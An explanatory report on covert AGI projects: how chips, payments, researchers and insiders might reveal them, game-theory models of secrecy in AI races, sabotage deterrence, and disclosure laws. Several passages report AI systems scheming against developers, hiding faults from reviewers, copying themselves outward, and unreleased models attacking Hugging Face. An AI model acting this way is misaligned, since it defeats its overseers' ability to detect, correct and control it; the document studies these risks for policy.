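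The limit also doesn't apply to every kind of hidden project. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them. If a secret project rented 200,000 chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI would still count them as Microsoft's. A Chinese state project could use many of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China without anyone noticing a gap in the figures.

Chip accounting would work better if governments tracked each new chip from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the special memory they need. Partly because this supply chain is so narrow, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). But tracking new chips wouldn't locate those sold before it started, which would remain useful for years.

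### Money and purchases

Banks, auditors, suppliers and tax offices can see payments that the public can't. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $380 million and one with 1,000 about $38 million. A bank might ask why a company with no products was spending $380 million, but $38 million is an ordinary investment for a medium-sized business.

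Financial investigators could also combine many weak signs. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal modelled on checks against money laundering, suggests linking public records of building permits, grid-connection requests, water use and job advertisements. A new company that appeared in all of them would deserve a closer look even if no single record looked suspicious.

Chip smuggling to China is a real-world test of how well outsiders can trace hidden purchases. US law restricts exports of the best AI chips to China, so smugglers have had good reason to conceal their sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (middle estimate 660,000). Direct evidence from court cases and journalists accounts for nearly 300,000.

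Investigators found evidence of about 45% of the smuggled compute if the middle estimate is right, and less than 20% if the true amount is at the top of the range. These shares are only as reliable as the estimate of how much they missed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

Journalists found much of this evidence through interviews and documents. Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that reporters from The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) reports that the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge to trace at least $1 billion of chips over three months. US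 prosecutors have since charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over shipments worth at least $500 million.

Chip smuggling probably leaves more evidence than a covert AGI project would, because smugglers have to find customers. A project that bought chips for its own use would deal with far fewer people. But smuggled chips can go to many buyers in small batches, while a large project has to gather its chips in one place or connect them.

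Knowing who bought a chip doesn't show what they use it for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American computing power unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are. Such checks would also help find a secret project that rents its chips.

### Researchers who go quiet

A covert project needs researchers, and their colleagues are the most likely to notice them leaving. Universities, conference organisers and rival companies would notice too. The public can see job advertisements and publication records, but only someone who knows the field well would realise that researchers important to such a project have stopped publishing, as Flerov did with nuclear physics.

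Suppose a project recruits 50 people from a field of 5,000, and 250 others stop publishing that year because they have changed jobs, retired or moved to a company that doesn't publish. Only one in six of these 300 researchers would work for the project, and their silence alone wouldn't show which ones. But if 20 of the 50 came from a speciality with 40 researchers, the other 20 would almost certainly notice.

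Intelligence agencies can go further and find out where the missing researchers live and who pays them. Scher suggests adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which systematically reads scientific papers to help check whether countries are keeping nuclear agreements. Reading papers could catch people who openly break a ban on AI research, perhaps because they disagree with it, but the useful sign of a covert project would be the absence of expected papers.

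Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found that two proposed checks on where researchers work, while six proposed satellite surveillance. Checks on researchers may become less useful if AI systems take over most AI research. Scher expects that compute would then be the only thing a project really needs, and few researchers would have to disappear to work on it.

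### People who talk

Every extra person who knows about a project is another who might reveal it. If N people each have a probability q of talking in any year, and they decide independently, the probability that the project stays secret for t years is:

P(secret) = (1 − q)^(N × t)

A covert project has a strong reason to stay small. If each person has a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, a project with 1,000 people has a 37% chance of staying secret for one year and a 5% chance of staying secret for three. With 50 people, the chances are 95% and 86%.

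How likely a person is to talk depends heavily on the circumstances. Biopreparat had roughly 30,000 employees, including several thousand scientists and technicians, and kept its scale secret for about 15 years. If every employee had known enough to expose it, one important defection in that time would mean a rate of about 1 in 450,000 per person per year. Many probably knew much less, so the rate among those who understood the work would have been higher. In 2026, by contrast, more than two dozen people talked to one journalist about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

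Insiders can also explain what a project is for, which a picture of a building can't show. Builders, electricians and suppliers may know where a site is without knowing what it does. Senior researchers know the most, but there are fewer of them and they may believe in the project. Anyone who wants to talk also needs someone to tell, and whistleblower laws may give them little protection if the secret work is legal.

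### Searching under an international agreement

Today a company can usually train a model in secret without breaking any law, so secrecy isn't evidence of a crime. Scher considers a different situation, in which countries have agreed to ban some AI research and want to know whether anyone is cheating. He lists 28 ways to check, eight of which target covert projects.

Scher puts whistleblowers first. His model is a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A covert state project would be unlikely to pay any penalty, so the reward would have to come from somewhere else. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which could matter more than money to someone in a dictatorship.

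Intelligence agencies could also monitor known companies and researchers by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and looking for payments for chips or staff. To find unknown projects, they would first have to work out who might be running one. Countries have accepted some intelligence gathering before, in arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START, which allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors and banned interference with them. Scher warns that AI research is probably harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

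Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors do with staff at chemical sites. Someone from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent abuse. Researchers could easily lie, but lying would be riskier if inspectors already had records to check the answers against.

That convention also lets member countries request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which isn't allowed to refuse. No country has used this right, so nobody knows whether a country that was cheating would let the inspectors in. For AI, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of buildings, files and computers. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments, so a search might find evidence even after the chips were gone.

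The other mechanisms on this list are weaker or more speculative. Leaders could publicly order their staff to report secret projects, as the head of the CIA did in 1973 for activities outside the agency's legal authority. Investigators could pose as a secret project and see who offered to join it or rent it chips. They could also use lie detector tests, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require their own staff to take, though scientists haven't established that these work well for screening.

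Some checks on known sites could also reveal a hidden project. A group might develop a method on a small secret cluster and then need a much larger, monitored one to use it. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could notice a method that nobody had published or declared. Unexpected improvements in a model could prompt an investigation. But neither check would work if the group also kept its large training run away from the monitored sites.

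Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and that secret data centres would be the hardest problem. He warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Paying whistleblowers carries little of that risk, while reading researchers' messages carries a lot.

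### Combining the methods

Several unreliable methods can be quite effective together. Suppose that satellite searches, financial investigations and whistleblowers would each find a given project half the time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

Suppose three detection methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden project. If their failures are independent, at least one method finds it 87.5% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, the second and third methods add nothing, and the chance stays at 50%. A very small project could come close to this second case, because it needs only a small building, little money and few people.

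Most cases would be somewhere in between. Suppose that a fifth of projects are so well hidden that all three methods fail, and that each method independently finds 62.5% of the rest. Each method still finds half of all projects, but the three together now find only about 76%:

0.8 × (1 − 0.375^3) ≈ 0.76

Investigators also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose they use three independent methods, each of which wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites and detects a real project half the time. A search of 10,000 innocent sites would produce about 300 false alarms. Requiring at least two methods to agree would reduce that to about three, but investigators would then find a real project only 50% of the time. An agency might therefore follow up any single alarm with a cheap check, such as a new satellite picture, and wait for a second method to flag the site before asking for an inspection.

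These numbers also affect how strongly a failed search counts as evidence against a hidden project. In the earlier example, an outsider started with a 5% probability that a covert AGI project existed. If three independent methods with a combined success rate of 87.5% found nothing, that probability would fall to about 0.7%. With a combined success rate of 76%, it would fall to about 1.3%.

The outsider could draw that conclusion only if they knew that someone had made all three searches and would have announced a discovery. Journalists usually publish what they find, but an intelligence agency may keep quiet to protect an informant or because its government wants to copy the work. The public could therefore still be guessing about a project that a foreign government had known about for years.

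## Does secrecy make a race to AGI safer or more dangerous?

If outsiders can't reliably find a hidden project or tell how far it has got, rival developers have to guess whether they are ahead. A developer that fears it is behind may skip safety tests to catch up. But a developer that knows a rival is only three weeks behind also has a strong reason to skip them, to stay ahead. Researchers have used game theory to work out when secrecy makes the race more dangerous and when it makes it safer.

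### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

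A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know everything about each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most about s − Δ to the laggard, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as the first number is no larger than the second. The highest safety level the leader can afford is the one that makes them equal:

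s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the leader's expected value would fall from 0.4 to 0.15. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, even though both teams would prefer a safer race.

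### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared this race with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions. At μ = 2, dropping every precaution makes up for only half of the largest possible gap in capability.

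Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks, but a weak team wins only if the other is even weaker, which becomes unlikely as μ grows. If both teams know each other's capability as well, two strong teams will also cut corners when their capabilities are close, and close races remain fairly common even at a high μ.

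The summary of *Racing to the Precipice* says that danger increases the more teams know about each other, which is a broader claim than these results support. In the first two rows of the table, a race in which everyone knows both capabilities is safer than one in which each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their discussion. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row.

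Secrecy between companies can't leave them completely ignorant, because each company can still test its own models. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now know much more about what their next model will do, although they may still not know what reaching AGI would take. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, and which is better depends on enmity and on how much ability matters.

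The risk also depends on the number of teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% if capabilities are public, and from 56% to 72% if they are private.

All these results depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that information changes how hard the teams race but not how well they understand safety. In the model, no outsider ever reads a team's test results and finds a mistake.

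### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the lower score can get lucky. If k1 and k2 are the scores, state 1 wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k1 − k2)))

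The number m sets how strongly the difference in scores affects who wins. If state 1 scores 0.2 higher than its rival, it wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, and with public information the leader again chooses a safety level of Δ/e.

The result can reverse when luck matters more. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information safer than private information when m was below about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.2 in score wins 77% of the time. Secrecy was safer above that value, but its advantage nearly disappears when luck plays no part, because the 2013 formulas then give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

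When luck plays a large part in the race, openness is safer than secrecy because states can see that dropping precautions would gain them little. Two states that know they are close also know it would barely change their chances of winning, and a state that knows it is far behind has even less reason to do it. Under secrecy, a weak state doesn't know how strong its rival is, so it may drop precautions anyway.

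Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and to rise later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take, and it put far more money into building a bomb quickly.

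AI has features of both stages. A developer can predict some of a large model's results from small training runs, which suggests a high m in the race to build the next model. But nobody knows whether present methods lead to AGI, so luck could still decide the race to AGI. If m rises as AGI gets closer, secrecy about capabilities would be most harmful now and might reduce the pressure to cut corners near the end of the race.

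Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical examples of both effects. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, though few of its neighbours could have joined one. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their model, so the examples don't test it.

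In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so when enmity is high, both take fewer precautions, whatever they know about each other. This version seems closer to AI, because an AI system doesn't have to be the world's best to do serious harm.

### Bluffing, spying and repeated play

The teams can't choose what to reveal in either model. In reality, a leader has a reason to exaggerate its lead, because it wants rivals to think that catching up is hopeless. Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force, and the United States built more missiles of its own. Rivals who expect a bluff will want evidence, which a company can't easily provide for an AI system it keeps secret.

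Exaggeration can also make winning a race look more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to cut corners on safety for little advantage. A company that boasts about an unreleased model to impress investors might therefore make its rivals less careful, even if the model is ordinary.

The models also leave out espionage. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A spy can steal methods as well as information about progress, so a team's capability can change during the race. One side may also know a great deal about a rival that knows nothing about it.

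Finally, the teams choose their safety levels only once, whereas real developers can respond to their rivals over many years. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis of a race over time, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side has a reason to keep the pact as long as the other does. But this works only if each can notice when the other breaks it, and openness makes that easier, a benefit that doesn't arise in a model where teams choose only once.

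Knowing that a rival is far behind can also reassure the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a weak laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that can't see how weak its rival is may hurry for no reason.

### Arguments for keeping research secret

These models also leave out how publication affects the technology. A published method can help anyone build a more powerful AI, including people who take fewer precautions.

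The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, stopped publishing most of its work partly because it couldn't predict which of its ideas would also help people build more capable AI. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how a safe AI could work. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes a policy of keeping results internal unless MIRI decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

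MIRI illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing an AI safety idea like that would be harmless. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to how researchers developed machine learning. A safety idea could turn out to be like either one, and it might take years to find out which. MIRI could still publish a withheld result later, but publication was irreversible.

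Secrecy also seemed to help the researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. This is plausible, but the only evidence is their own impressions. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, which it considered a real drawback.

The argument for withholding this kind of research is weaker if AGI is near. MIRI noted that if existing methods were almost enough to build AGI, its theories would be less likely to affect AI capabilities. It kept withholding research partly because its staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come. A company that already trains frontier models has a more immediate concern, because publishing its methods might help a competitor within weeks.

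Secrecy can also give a leader time to be careful. Suppose a new AI needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. If rivals have the same methods and are only a month behind, a leader that stops to do the work will lose its lead. A leader whose secret methods have put it a year ahead can do the work and still finish first. It could also accept safety measures that make the AI slower or more expensive.

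But the leading companies may not have that much time, since even open models were only about four months behind in May 2026, and closed competitors may be closer. A leader also needs to know that it is ahead. If its rivals are equally secretive, it may be a year ahead and still not dare to stop for six months. And a company can spend the extra time making its AI more capable.

Secret methods also make it harder for small groups to compete. Suppose AGI requires three new ideas, a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one within a year, and a team of ten has a 65% chance. If two of the ideas are public, the team is 6.5 times as likely as the lone researcher to find the third. If each has to find all three independently, the team is far more likely to succeed:

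0.651^3 / 0.1^3 ≈ 276

Having fewer competitors usually makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Having fewer also raises the chance that one large company or government gets AGI first and keeps it to itself.

The remaining argument for secrecy is that secrets are harder to steal if fewer people know them. Limiting who knows a secret works better against a competitor or a criminal than against a foreign government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

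### Who would check a secret AGI?

In both game-theory models, a developer knows exactly how safe its AI is. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project is largely about what happens if the developer is wrong about that. He expects that only a few dozen people would check whether a secret AGI was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

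Kokotajlo is most worried about faults that make an AI try to stop people from finding and fixing them. If the AI is more capable than the people checking it and has access to many of the company's systems, one such fault could be catastrophic. He compares AGI developers with SpaceX's engineers, who still lose rockets despite having well-tested physics and detailed simulations, but learn from the failures. AGI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes an AI's goals, and they may not get a second attempt.

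Having more reviewers could make a fault much more likely to be found. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, and they work independently, 30 reviewers have about a 26% chance of finding it and 300 have about a 95% chance. Kokotajlo thinks openness could bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. Adding reviewers would help much less if they all used the same tests and the fault didn't show up in them.

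Outsiders may also help more with safety than with capability. A company soon finds out if its model can't write good code, but it may keep believing that a dangerous model is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Outsiders have less reason to believe that.

A company could get some of this help by showing its models to a few trusted evaluators in private. Kokotajlo suggests that companies instead give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally. The companies would also publish their best internal test scores and a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public. Employees could openly criticise the safety case without asking permission.

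With such wide access, competitors might train their own models on the model's outputs (distillation), and monitoring ten thousand people well would be difficult. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he thinks the benefits outweigh this. He wouldn't publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.

Kokotajlo also worries that even if the AGI did exactly what its developers wanted, a few people would control something that could help them take over the US government. He imagines they might start with a smaller abuse, such as asking their AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they made earlier. He expects the company to let the president in on the secret, so that the president would see any whistleblower as a traitor.

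A supporter of secrecy could reply that responsible people need to reach AGI before anyone worse does. Kokotajlo used to believe something like this. He now thinks the situation would be so chaotic that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse their power.

He also used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, the main danger of openness in the game-theory models disappears. His view seems too strong for 2026, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a model to improve security. Companies that still trade some speed for safety could stop if they learned that a rival was close.

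Much of the disagreement shrinks if we separate the kinds of information a company could disclose. MIRI was worried about ideas that others could use to build AI, while Kokotajlo mainly wants people to know what the latest models can do and why their developers think the models are safe. A company could publish its safety evidence, and often its safety techniques, without explaining how it trained the model. Whether to publish capabilities is a harder question. Outsiders need this information to prepare and to hold a company to account, but rivals can also use it to judge how close the race is.

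### When a government overestimates its rival

Misjudging a rival can be more dangerous than either secrecy or openness would be if everyone judged the situation correctly. In the earlier race, with a true lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a well-informed leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.05, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

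If the leader makes the opposite mistake and thinks its lead is 0.5, it takes every precaution. A rival that notices can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is only about 20%. The world is safer, but the leader loses the race. A government that cares most about winning therefore has a reason to assume the worst about a hidden rival, even though this makes disaster more likely.

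Fear of a German bomb had this effect in the Second World War. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Correcting a mistake may not end the race. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles when it learned in 1961 that there was no missile gap, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues present the build-up as a result of American uncertainty, but most of it happened after the United States knew it was ahead.

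*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If the US government started a secret AGI project just in case China had one, and Chinese intelligence found out, China would have a good reason to start its own. Each government could then point to the other's project as proof that it had been right to start one.

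### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states can discourage a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly damage a training run or its data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site or threaten a wider conflict.

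Some researchers believe that states can already deter each other from racing to AGI by threatening sabotage, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. A state that expects a rival to sabotage its project before it is finished may decide not to start.

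Rivals have to find the project first. Let p be the chance that they find and disable it in time, G what the state would gain by finishing, and L what it would lose if they succeeded. The threat deters the state only if:

p > G / (G + L)

If a state's possible gain and loss are equal, the threat deters it only when p, the chance that rivals find and disable the project in time, is more than 50%. Suppose rivals have a 60% chance of finding a project in time and an 80% chance of disabling it if they do. Then p is 48%, slightly too low to deter the state. For a closed team inside a known company, the chance of discovery might be only 20%, which makes p 16%. The threat would then deter only a state that stood to lose more than five times as much as it could gain.

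Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that undeclared data centres are easy to detect from satellites, which is too optimistic for small or well-hidden sites. Satellites also can't reveal secret work in a known data centre. Rivals could also have little time to detect a secret project. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a rival that took six months to notice would have missed five years' worth of progress at the normal pace.

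They do recognise that states need to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers, because a frightened government might otherwise attack both. They suggest that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. In an idea they call speculative, AI systems could inspect a site's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, without revealing the developer's secrets.

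Barnett and Scher agree that mutual deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. They cite cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of the German one, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea as precedents for sabotage. These cases show that states will attack dangerous projects, but they aren't good evidence for mutual deterrence, because in each case the target could do little to the attacker's programme.

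*Against racing to AGI* (2025) views deterrence more favourably than racing because deterrence slows both sides down, but it also warns of military escalation. If better monitoring and security made AI projects resistant to covert sabotage, a missile attack might be the only threat left, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. A threatened state might not believe the threat, or might believe it and attack first.

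Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a developer may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault. That helps the attacker avoid retaliation, but a developer that blames a software bug will fix it and try again. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates. But a developer that knows about the threat has a stronger reason to hide its project or spread it over several sites.

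### Agreeing to slow down

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary pause could work, because each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control its speed. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* also called for a more measured pace of development. Both proposals depend on developers being able to trust that their rivals have slowed down too.

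Outsiders can't tell from a company's releases whether it has stopped training stronger models. A company that stopped and one that kept training them for internal use would both release nothing new, so they could look the same from outside for months. The second company might even appear more cautious, because the public would see it withholding powerful models.

A company could gain a large advantage by cheating on an agreement to slow down. Suppose two companies agree to develop AI at half speed for six months, but one secretly continues at full speed. It would gain three months of normal progress over the other, which is not much less than open models' lag behind closed ones. The gain would be larger if its hidden models also sped up its research.

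Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance of getting caught. If the gain is worth three months of progress and losing the other side's cooperation would cost the equivalent of twelve, cheating pays when the chance of detection is below 25%:

3 > p × 12, so p < 0.25

To make detection likely, someone has to see inside each company and know how much compute it uses for research, which models it is training, and how much of the research its AI systems do. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could check some of this. But a rival would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report a broken promise, and AI companies have tried to control what evaluators publish.

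Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that, in a close race, telling each company exactly how capable its rival's best model is could make both less careful. Evaluators could instead report only whether each company had stayed within an agreed limit, which would reveal less about who was ahead. The limit would have to cover internal models as well as releases, because otherwise both companies could continue the race in secret.

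Governments would need more than evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who can't rule out a covert project elsewhere. Each government would have to be confident that the known companies in the other country had slowed down and that nobody had moved the work to a hidden site.

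## What must developers disclose by law, and what do the rules miss?

Most rules for frontier AI apply in full only when a developer releases a model. Before that, a company can use the model internally for months while telling outsiders little about it. California and New York have partly closed this gap, and the European Union may have too, depending on how courts interpret its law. None makes a company publish its training methods, and none has a reliable way to find a developer that stays silent.

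### Why release is a poor trigger

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which the non-profit evaluator METR published in January 2025, explains why testing a product just before release doesn't work for powerful AI. Such testing works well for cars and toys because most of the danger is to the people who use them. But thieves could steal an AI model that the company has never released, or employees could misuse it. The model itself could also pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but theft remains possible as long as the trained weights exist.

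METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before employees start using a model widely, and to publish their policies for unreleased models. It points out that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models supports METR's argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also sells a tool for monitoring AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the order of events isn't in dispute.

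*AI Behind Closed Doors*, written by Stix and colleagues for Apollo, recommends that companies test a model for scheming (an AI secretly working against its developers) before using it internally. Each company would also decide which employees may use the model, set up two internal bodies to supervise its use, and plan for emergencies with the government. The recommendation most relevant to secrecy is that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected officials. Governments could offer energy or better security in return.

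Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public or commercial release. Regulators can argue for this broader reading, but companies can dispute it until a court decides.

In November 2026 Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies: Policymakers Need Visibility Today*. Apollo uses "handoff" to mean people giving AI systems significant power to make decisions, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*. If a company handed over its research in this way, a regulator who heard about models only at release might not learn of one until it had helped build its successor.

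### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also assess the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

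These duties may not apply to a model that only its developer uses. The Act regulates general-purpose models placed on the market, but it also covers AI systems that companies put into service for their own use. According to an explanatory passage, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that the Act would cover most models in serious internal use, because companies usually connect them to tools and internal data. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memo that also argues for including internal deployment. This reading seems fair, but nobody has tested it in court. An American company could argue that it hasn't put a model into service in the EU if only its staff in California use it.

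The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers systems such as models built for safety experiments, but not a company using AI to speed up its own commercial research. The Act also excludes development work before a system goes into service, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government could therefore run a secret military AGI project without having to report it to the Commission under the Act.

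Even if the Act covers an internal model, the regulator may not learn much about it. Under the Code, a developer prepares a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. Before that, the regulator mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures and any reports of serious incidents. It needs a reason to ask for more.

### California, New York and Illinois

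California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight. Every quarter, the developer also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of these assessments. It has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. So state officials could know about risks from a model that the public has never heard of.

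How much officials know depends on the company. Kwon and Casper note that developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. Officials receive summaries without the test results behind them, and the law doesn't provide for independent checks.

A quarterly report also suits a finished product better than a model that keeps changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more each day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company could treat each change as too small to report.

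Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

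California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. He called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to examine these allegations. But if the number is even roughly right, the state can't have learned much about the other incidents from a rule that didn't require a report on the most famous one.

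SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and must give those who report monthly updates on what has been done. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains a hidden model but has no safety duties might not qualify, even though that engineer could know more about the model than anyone else.

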